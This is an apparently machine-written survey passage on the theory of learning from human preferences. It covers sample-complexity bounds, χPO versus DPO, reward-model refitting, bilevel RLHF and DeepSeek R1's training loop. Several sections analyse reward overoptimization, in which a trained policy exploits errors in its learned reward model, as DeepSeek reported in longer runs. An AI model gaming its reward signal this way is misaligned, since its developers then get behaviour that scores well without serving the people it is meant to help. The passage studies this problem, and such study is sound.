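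Chen and colleagues' algorithm is optimistic. In each round it does the following:

1. It chooses a Q-function and a reward function together, looking for a high predicted return, a small Bellman error and a good fit to the scores so far.
2. For each h from 1 to H, it runs one episode that follows the new policy for h steps and a fixed reference policy after that.

Switching policies partway through an episode helps assign credit to individual actions. Episodes that switch after step 4 and those that switch after step 5 follow the same policy at every step except step 5, so any difference in their average scores must come from the action chosen at that step.

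With coverability C and episodes of H steps, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after about CH³/ε² episodes, multiplied by the logarithm of the covering number of the function classes. This is about H times as many episodes as a comparable algorithm needs when it observes a reward at each step. When the feedback is comparisons, a person judges each episode against one from the reference policy. This multiplies the bound by 4e^(2β)/β², where β is the log-odds that a person prefers the best possible trajectory to the worst. This factor is about 30 for β = 1 and 19 million for β = 10.

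It would be a mistake to compare H³ here with Ren and Xie's H⁴, because the two papers measure returns on different scales.

| Work | Largest return | Trajectories, as published | With returns rescaled to at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, fixed data | 1 | H³C/ε² | H³C/ε² |
| Ren and Xie, fixed data | H | H⁴C/ε² | H²C/ε² |
| Chen and colleagues, exploration | 1 | H³C/ε² | H³C/ε² |

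C is coverability in the last row and a step ratio in the other rows. The settings differ even after rescaling, because Ren and Xie's step rewards become at most 1/H each, while in the other two papers, a single step's reward can equal the entire return.

#### Two steps that hide the answer

Step rewards can still be exponentially more informative than totals. In an example by Chen and colleagues, the agent chooses one of many directions in d-dimensional space, and one unknown direction is best. Let x measure how well the chosen direction agrees with the best one, with x = 1 for a perfect match and at most 2/3 for any other choice. The two steps of the episode then earn

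first step: (1 + x + bonus)/3, second step: (1 − x)/3

where the bonus is x − 2/3 if that is positive and zero otherwise.

For x = 0.3 the rewards are 0.433 and 0.233, and for x = −0.6 they are 0.133 and 0.533. Both pairs add up to 0.667, as does the pair for every other direction except the best one, which earns 0.778. An agent that sees the second reward can calculate x and move towards the best direction, which takes about d²/ε² episodes. If it sees only totals, it has to try directions one by one, and with d = 100 there can be over 600 million. A person comparing two wrong directions would have no reason to prefer either.

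The example doesn't contradict the upper bound, because each direction leads to its own state and the coverability is as large as the number of directions. But it shows that a simple reward structure, which keeps the eluder dimension small, may stop helping once the learner sees only totals.

#### Why fitting the reward first can fail

Chen and colleagues show that fitting a reward function to the scores and then exploring with a standard algorithm, though simpler, can leave the agent stuck. Their example has two steps, two actions at each step and two candidate reward functions.

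| | True reward | Wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
| First step, either action | 0.20 | 0 |
| Second step, action A | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Second step, action B | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Total for an episode ending in A | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Total for an episode ending in B | 0.39 | 0.39 |

As long as every episode ends in B, the two reward functions fit the scores equally well. If the fitting procedure selects the wrong one, B appears better to the exploration algorithm. The algorithm is optimistic about the Q-function but treats the fitted reward as correct, so it never tries A and loses 0.01 in every episode. An algorithm that chooses the reward and the Q-function together would find that the true reward fits equally well and predicts 0.40 for A. It would then try A, and the score would rule out the wrong reward.

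The loss in this example is small and occurs only if every tie is broken the wrong way. An agent that sometimes acted at random would eventually produce the episode that exposes the mistake, but in a maze with many turns this might take far too long. Jia and colleagues can safely fit the reward first because they assume the data already cover every policy the learner might choose.

### Putting a neural network into the bound

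Most earlier guarantees for exploring with preferences depend on the eluder dimension, which is enormous even for a single ReLU unit. Chen and colleagues' bound depends on the covering number instead. For a ReLU network with W nonzero weights, the logarithm of the covering number is roughly proportional to W, so an ordinary network fits into the theorem. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

episodes: C × H³ × W/ε², regret: at most ε + C × H² × (approximation error)

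If the true functions have smoothness α and d inputs, a network can match them everywhere to within about W^(−α/d). For the second part of the regret to be no larger than ε, the network needs

W = (CH²/ε)^(d/α)

When a learner sees only totals or comparisons, halving its regret for α = 2 and d = 10 takes 2⁷ = 128 times as many episodes, the same factor as in ordinary regression.

The theorem multiplies the approximation error by CH², which is 1,000 for C = 10 and H = 10. To keep the regret near 0.1, the network must be accurate to 0.0001 at every state and action. With α = 2 and d = 10, that takes about 10²⁰ weights and 10²⁶ episodes. Very smooth functions of few inputs are easier to approximate. With α = 4 and d = 4, the same accuracy takes about 10,000 weights and 10 billion episodes. Learning from comparisons multiplies the number of episodes by about another 30 if β = 1.

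Bellman completeness also requires a third network class that can approximate the result of applying the recursion to any candidate Q-function with any candidate reward. If the transition probabilities are smooth, this approximation can be built, for example, by adding the candidate reward network to a second network that predicts the next step's value.

The algorithm also has to solve a max-min problem in every round. It maximises over the Q-function and the reward, but calculating the Bellman error for each pair requires minimising over the third class. The theorem assumes an exact solution, but with neural networks, no method guarantees one for any of these searches. Chen and colleagues describe this kind of optimisation as computationally inefficient.

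Chen and colleagues offer a simpler algorithm for environments with deterministic transitions. There, the reward at each step equals the Q-value minus the best Q-value at the next state, so a Q-function is enough to predict the total score. The learner needs no separate reward class or completeness assumption, and the max-min problem becomes a plain maximisation. The approximation error is multiplied by CH instead of CH², which reduces the network in the first example from 10²⁰ weights to 10¹⁵. They prove this result for numerical scores, but their theorem for comparisons covers only the max-min version.

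## Do the guarantees cover the training loops used in practice?

Li and colleagues' evaluation theorem applies to a policy chosen independently of the data. In a training loop, the policy depends on the learned reward, including its errors. Let V(π) be the true value of a policy and V̂(π) its value under the learned reward. If π* is the best policy and π̂ is the one that training produces, then

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

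The left-hand side is the trained policy's shortfall. The first bracket on the right is how much the learned reward underestimates the best policy. A guarantee for a fixed policy can bound it, because the best policy doesn't depend on the comparisons. The middle bracket is positive only if training misses a policy with a higher learned reward, and more computation can reduce it without new human data. The last bracket is how much the learned reward overestimates the trained policy. It is the hardest to bound, because training chose that policy for its high learned reward.

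### Why the chosen policy is overrated

Suppose a policy can give any of 1,000 replies, each with a true value of 0. The learned reward of each reply has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error averages zero for a reply picked in advance, but training picks the reply with the highest learned reward, and that reply's error averages about 0.32. With a million replies, it averages about 0.49.

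The mistake does no harm while all the replies are equally good. If we add one reply worth 0.2, whose reward the model has learned exactly, training will almost certainly still choose one of the worthless replies, and the policy loses 0.2. The three bracketed terms average 0, 0.2 − 0.32 = −0.12, and 0.32.

Uneven data make this worse. If ten of the 1,000 worthless replies rarely appear in the comparisons, the errors in their learned rewards might have a standard deviation of 0.5. One of those ten then gets the highest learned reward about 95% of the time, so training moves the policy towards the replies that the data cover worst.

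One remedy is to collect data that cover every policy that training might choose. Another is the caution in Zhu and colleagues' and Zhan and colleagues' methods. Suppose a learner can compute a low estimate V₋(π) that, with high probability, is below the true value of every policy, and picks the policy with the highest V₋. Then

V(π̂) ≥ V₋(π̂) ≥ V₋(π*)

and the shortfall is at most V(π*) − V₋(π*). The data only have to cover the best policy. Computing such estimates for a large language model is difficult, so developers usually rely on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty for leaving the starting policy.

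### A stronger penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent this problem, which researchers call overoptimization. They study one-step problems. Let π₀ be the starting policy, which also produced the responses that people compared, and let C(π) be the average, over responses from π, of their probability under π divided by their probability under π₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

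average reward error under π ≤ √C(π) × (root-mean-square reward error under π₀)

C(π) equals the chi-squared divergence from π₀, up to a constant shift and scale. A chi-squared penalty therefore limits the factor by which reward errors can grow as the policy moves away from π₀.

The KL penalty allows much larger moves, because the best policy's probabilities grow exponentially with r̂/τ, where τ is the penalty weight. If the objective includes both penalties, the ratio z of new to old probability satisfies

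τ × (z + log z) = r̂ + constant

so at high rewards z grows roughly in proportion to r̂/τ instead of exponentially. Suppose π₀ gives a bad response once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model wrongly assigns it 1 and everything else 0. With τ = 0.1, the policies that maximise the two objectives are very different.

| Penalty | Probability of the overrated response | Error multiplier √C(π) |
|---|---|---|
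| KL only | 69% | 69 |
| KL and chi-squared | 0.09% | about 1 |

The stronger penalty is a disadvantage when the reward model is right. If the rare response really were worth 1, the second policy would hardly ever produce it. Lowering τ to 0.001 would raise the response's probability to about 10%.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues build this penalty into a method called χPO, which changes one line of DPO: where DPO's score for a response uses log z, χPO's uses z + log z. It also clips large differences between scores. With n comparisons and a well-chosen τ, the shortfall relative to any policy π* is at most on the order of

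V × e^(2R) × √(C(π*) × log(number of policies in the class)/n)

where R is the reward range and V limits the score differences. The bound contains C(π*) but not the coverage of any other policy. However, e^(2R) is 7.4 for R = 1 and 485 million for R = 10. The best τ also depends on C(π*), which the developer doesn't know. A choice that avoids this problem replaces √C(π*) with C(π*).

The theorem assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the policy class contains the best policy under the combined penalty, and that training finds the exact optimum. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also construct a problem in which χPO's regret shrinks as 1/√n and DPO's only as 1/log n, even with the best τ for each. Starting from 1,000 comparisons, halving the regret would take about 4,000 in total for χPO and a million for DPO.

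They compared the methods on a summarisation task, using several penalty weights and numbers of passes over the data.

| Penalty weight τ | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is a standard setting for DPO, and the difference there is within the margin of error. The main benefit of χPO in this test is that a weak penalty or long training does much less damage, though its win rate still fell by 8.5 points over four passes at τ = 0.05.

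### Updating the reward model as the policy moves

A developer can also let the policy change and refit the reward model to its new responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) does this without collecting new comparisons. It starts from the case where no reward network in the class matches people's true reward. The reward model that best fits the starting policy's responses is then usually not the best one for a later policy, even with unlimited data, just as the straight line that best fits one part of a curve is usually not the best fit for another part.

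Their correction weights each recorded comparison of responses A and B by

[π(A)/π₀(A)] × [π(B)/π₀(B)]

where π is the current policy. If π is twice as likely as π₀ to produce A and three times as likely to produce B, the comparison counts six times. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the refitted model's loss on the current policy's responses approaches the best possible loss as data accumulate. The bound is proportional to the largest weight, which can be enormous. For two of the 100-token responses from the earlier example, each with a ratio of almost 14,000, the weight is about 190 million.

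In their language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They also refit the reward model only once every 100,000 training samples. The theorem doesn't cover either change, and they note that even the exact correction would not guarantee an optimal policy.

The method still worked well in practice. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, it won 73.6% of comparisons with reference summaries, as judged by a larger reward model, against 62.9% for PPO and 43.7% for DPO. But the method moves the centre of the KL penalty to the latest policy each time it refits the reward model. In a separate set of single runs, PPO won 59.6%, PPO with only this change won 67.5%, and the full method won 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. Most of the gain from the first refit may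 therefore come from the looser penalty rather than the reweighted comparisons.

### Optimising a reward that is already known

Even with a perfect reward model, training might fall short of the best policy. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* isolates this problem by assuming the learner knows the true rewards. The policy is trained on n prompts and evaluated on new ones. Three things contribute to its shortfall: the sampled prompts differ by chance from the full population, training stops short of the optimum on those prompts, and the policy performs differently on new prompts.

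After T steps the total is at most on the order of

T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2) for gradient ascent, and T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2) for stochastic gradient ascent

ignoring logarithms. Halving the first term takes 16 times as many steps with full gradients and 256 times as many with stochastic ones.

The proof assumes that the reward is linear in fixed features and that the policy has the matching exponential form. A single parameter setting is then best for every prompt, and under the paper's coverage condition, all points where the gradient is zero are equally good. A deep network that learns its own features generally has neither property.

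### Training the reward and the policy together

In systems like the one from 2017, the reward model shapes the policy, and the policy determines which new comparisons the reward model learns from. Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, treat this as a problem with two levels:

- **Inner problem:** for a given reward network, find the policy with the highest return under that reward.
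- **Outer problem:** choose the reward network that best predicts people's choices between trajectories from that policy.

Changing the reward network changes its predictions, but it also changes the policy and therefore the trajectories the network has to make predictions about. This second effect takes a lot of computation to calculate directly, because it requires the derivative of the best policy with respect to the reward. Gaur and colleagues estimate it with two policies, one that maximises the return under the current reward and one that maximises that return plus a small multiple c of the outer objective. Their estimate is the difference between the gradients of the two policies' returns with respect to the reward network's parameters, divided by c.

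The algorithm works as follows:

1. It runs the current policy, collects comparisons of the trajectories and stores the transitions.
2. It trains a Q-network on the stored transitions, taking rewards from the reward network.
3. It uses the Q-network and the comparisons to take one gradient step on each of the two policies, then repeats from step 1 a set number of times.
4. It collects new comparisons, takes one gradient step on the reward network and starts again.

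After about ε^(−7/2) samples, the squared shortfall in the outer objective is at most on the order of ε, plus errors that more samples do not remove. Halving the shortfall takes 4^(7/2) = 128 times as many samples, because ε must be divided by four. One of these errors is m^(−1/6) × D⁷, where m is the width of the Q-network and D is its depth. With three layers, reducing that term to 0.01 requires a width of about 10³², ignoring constants.

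#### The assumptions

The result covers gradient steps on neural networks, which most preference theorems do not, but it needs strong assumptions to reach a global optimum:

- **No bad stopping points.** Wherever the outer objective is far from its maximum, its gradient must be large. The second policy's objective must satisfy a similar condition.
- **A suitable reward class.** The class must contain the reward network that maximises the outer objective.
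- **No redundant weights.** Every small change in the policy's weights must change its behaviour. In a network of ReLU units, doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it changes nothing.
- **A sharp optimum.** The distance between a policy's weights and the best weights must be at most a constant times its shortfall in return. At a smooth peak, moving the weights by 0.01 costs only about 0.0001, so no constant works for arbitrarily small moves.
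- **Accurate approximation.** The Q-network must nearly satisfy Bellman completeness, and the policy's gradients must be able to represent the advantages of actions. Any remaining error stays in the bound.

These conditions exclude many ordinary networks. Gaur and colleagues cite earlier theorems with similar assumptions but do not show that a standard language model or robot controller meets the conditions.

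#### A good fit can come with a bad policy

The theorem bounds the shortfall in predicting comparisons, not in true return, and improving one can worsen the other. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe plan worth 4 and a gamble that yields 6 or 0 with equal chance. The safe plan is better because the gamble averages only 3. An agent optimizing the true reward always takes the safe plan, so people compare identical outcomes and the model can predict their choices only 50% of the time.

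Suppose the reward network wrongly assigns the safe plan a reward of 2. The agent then gambles, and half of the comparisons are between a reward of 6 and a reward of 0. The network assigns these choices an average probability of over 99%, and its average over all comparisons is about 75%. The outer objective is this average probability, so it is higher for the wrong reward and the worse policy. Comparisons that include the safe plan would reveal the mistake, but this policy never produces any.

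#### Later results

A follow-up, *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reduced the number of required samples to about ε^(−3). *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) reduced it further to ε^(−2) and dropped the assumption that the outer objective has no bad stopping points.

Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, examine the corresponding assumption about the policy's own objective. They construct a smooth policy that gives every action positive probability, with Q-functions that the critic can represent exactly, and show that training can still stop at a poor solution. In their own theorem, they avoid making the assumption everywhere by using a KL penalty strong enough to give the objective a single optimum in a small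 region around the reference policy, and they prove that training stays in that region with high probability.

The policy is a multilayer network, but the number of adjustable coordinates stays fixed as the network gets wider. The critic uses fixed features that must represent every Q-function that arises. States can be continuous, but the number of actions must be finite.

The theorem makes weaker assumptions but also guarantees less. After about ε^(−2) samples, the expected squared gradient of the outer objective is on the order of ε, so halving the typical gradient takes 16 times as many samples. A small gradient means that small changes to the reward network would barely improve the fit, but a very different network might be much better. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that its similar ε^(−2) result, for a simpler class of policies, does not imply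 global optimality.

### Learning without a reward model

Some methods avoid reward-model errors by estimating policy improvements directly from people's answers. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) does this for an agent that should be as helpful as possible while meeting a minimum standard of harmlessness.

For each state and action, the algorithm runs two trajectories from the state, one beginning with that action and the other following the current policy from the start. M people compare the two for helpfulness and harmlessness. If 73% find the first more helpful, the Bradley–Terry model implies that its total helpfulness reward was about 1 higher. Averaging these differences over several pairs of trajectories estimates the action's advantage. The algorithm then raises the probabilities of actions with high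 advantages. It increases the weight on harmlessness whenever people's ratings of single trajectories suggest that the policy falls below the harmlessness standard.

After T rounds, the average shortfall in helpfulness and the average violation of the standard are both at most on the order of

1/√T + L × √(log M/M) + γᴴ/(1−γ)

where H is the length of each trajectory and γ the discount factor. L measures how much an error in a choice probability can change the estimated return. At γ = 0.9, returns can reach 10, and L for the Bradley–Terry model is about 22,000, so this method does not escape the exponential factor either.

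The theorem concerns true returns and needs no reward network, but it covers only finite tables of states and actions and requires many human answers. To keep the feedback error in line with the first term, M, the number of people asked about each state-action pair in each round, must grow roughly as T log T, where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, 10 states, 4 actions and 100 rounds would require about 460 people for each of the 40 pairs in every round. With two questions per pair, they would give about 3.7 million answers.

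A second version changes the whole policy slightly in a random direction and asks people to compare trajectories from before and after the change. It doesn't need comparisons for every state and action, but its first error term shrinks only as T^(−1/4). Liu, Kline and Wei tested both versions with simulated feedback in an environment of the size given above and left deep networks to future work.

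#### When two stages beat one

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare two-stage training with DPO, another method that skips the reward model. They first assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so any difference comes from what the networks can represent. They measure performance as true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not |
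|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the best policy | both methods find the best policy | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy class does not | two-stage training is at least as good | either method can win |

A policy network often has a harder task than a reward model. Suppose that, under the starting model, a first word leads to an ending with reward 2 half the time and to one with reward 0 otherwise. A reward model can score each finished response by its ending. DPO's policy must also learn the value of the first word, which for τ = 1 is log(0.5e² + 0.5), or about 1.43. This value depends on the starting model as well as the reward, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

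Shi and colleagues use this effect to construct a two-word task in which two-stage training needs less data. The reward of the first word depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the reward model's squared error shrinks as k log(d)/n, while the error of DPO's implied reward shrinks as d/n. For k = 10 and d = 1,000, DPO's squared error is about 14 times as large, ignoring constants.

That advantage holds for a reward-fitting method that directly limits the number of features, which is usually very slow. For a faster method, they prove only √(k log(d)/n). The lower bound for DPO applies once n exceeds roughly d², where the faster method's guarantee is weaker than DPO's. The theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage for the faster method, which developers could run more easily.

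Shi and colleagues also trained a 774-million-parameter language model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, and the separate reward model did better than DPO's implied reward as the data shrank. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, an earlier analysis of linear rewards, found that the bounds for two-stage training depend on the size of the reward class and those for DPO on the size of the policy class. It also found that a reward outside the linear class adds a constant error to two-stage training, whereas adjusting the penalty can reduce the effect in DPO.

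### Comparison with a laboratory's training loop

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek described a full training loop in its 2025 *Nature* paper on the language model R1. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, fixed rules scored answers to problems such as mathematics and programming, and learned reward models scored answers to general requests. DeepSeek trained one of these reward models, for helpfulness, on 66,000 pairs of responses judged by another DeepSeek model. The last stage ran for 1,700 steps, but the developers used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because they found that longer use could lead the policy to exploit the reward model.

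| Work | What the theorem bounds | Policies covered | Training covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Zhan and colleagues | shortfall in true reward | any finite class that contains the best penalised policy, for one-step problems | exact best fit |
| Ackermann and colleagues | reward model's loss on the current policy's responses | any policy with bounded weights | exact best fit of the reward model |
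| Gaur and colleagues, 2024 | shortfall in predicting comparisons | networks that meet the conditions above | gradient steps |
| Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal | gradient of the prediction loss | networks close to the reference policy | gradient steps |
| Liu, Kline and Wei | shortfall in true return, and safety violations | finite tables | policy-gradient steps |

None of these theorems covers the update rule DeepSeek used, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A group of two responses with learned rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 therefore produces as strong an update as a group of two with rewards of 0 and 1. An analysis that tolerates small reward errors, such as Wang and colleagues' reduction, would have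 to account for how GRPO magnifies small reward differences.

The theorems in the table also don't cover training that mixes reward sources. They assume that all the feedback comes from fixed preferences, or from separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. But one network learned from both the rules and the reward models, so an update that improves its mathematics can change its answers to general requests. When a language model is the judge, even a perfect guarantee about the learned reward applies only to that model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

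The theory also doesn't cover the decision to use preference rewards for only 400 steps. Stopping early limits how far the policy can move, much as a penalty does, but none of these theorems lets a developer calculate when to stop from the comparisons. DeepSeek's developers chose the 400-step limit after seeing what happened in longer runs.
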